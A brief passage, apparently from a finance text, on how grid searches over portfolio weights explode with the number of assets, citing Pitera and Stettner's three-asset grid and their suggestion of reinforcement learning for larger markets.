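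Calculations of this kind quickly become too large as the number of assets grows, even without factors. Pitera and Stettner used a grid with steps of 2 percentage points for their three assets, which gives 1,326 possible mixes. Ten assets on the same grid would give about 12.6 billion. For larger markets, they suggest reinforcement learning.
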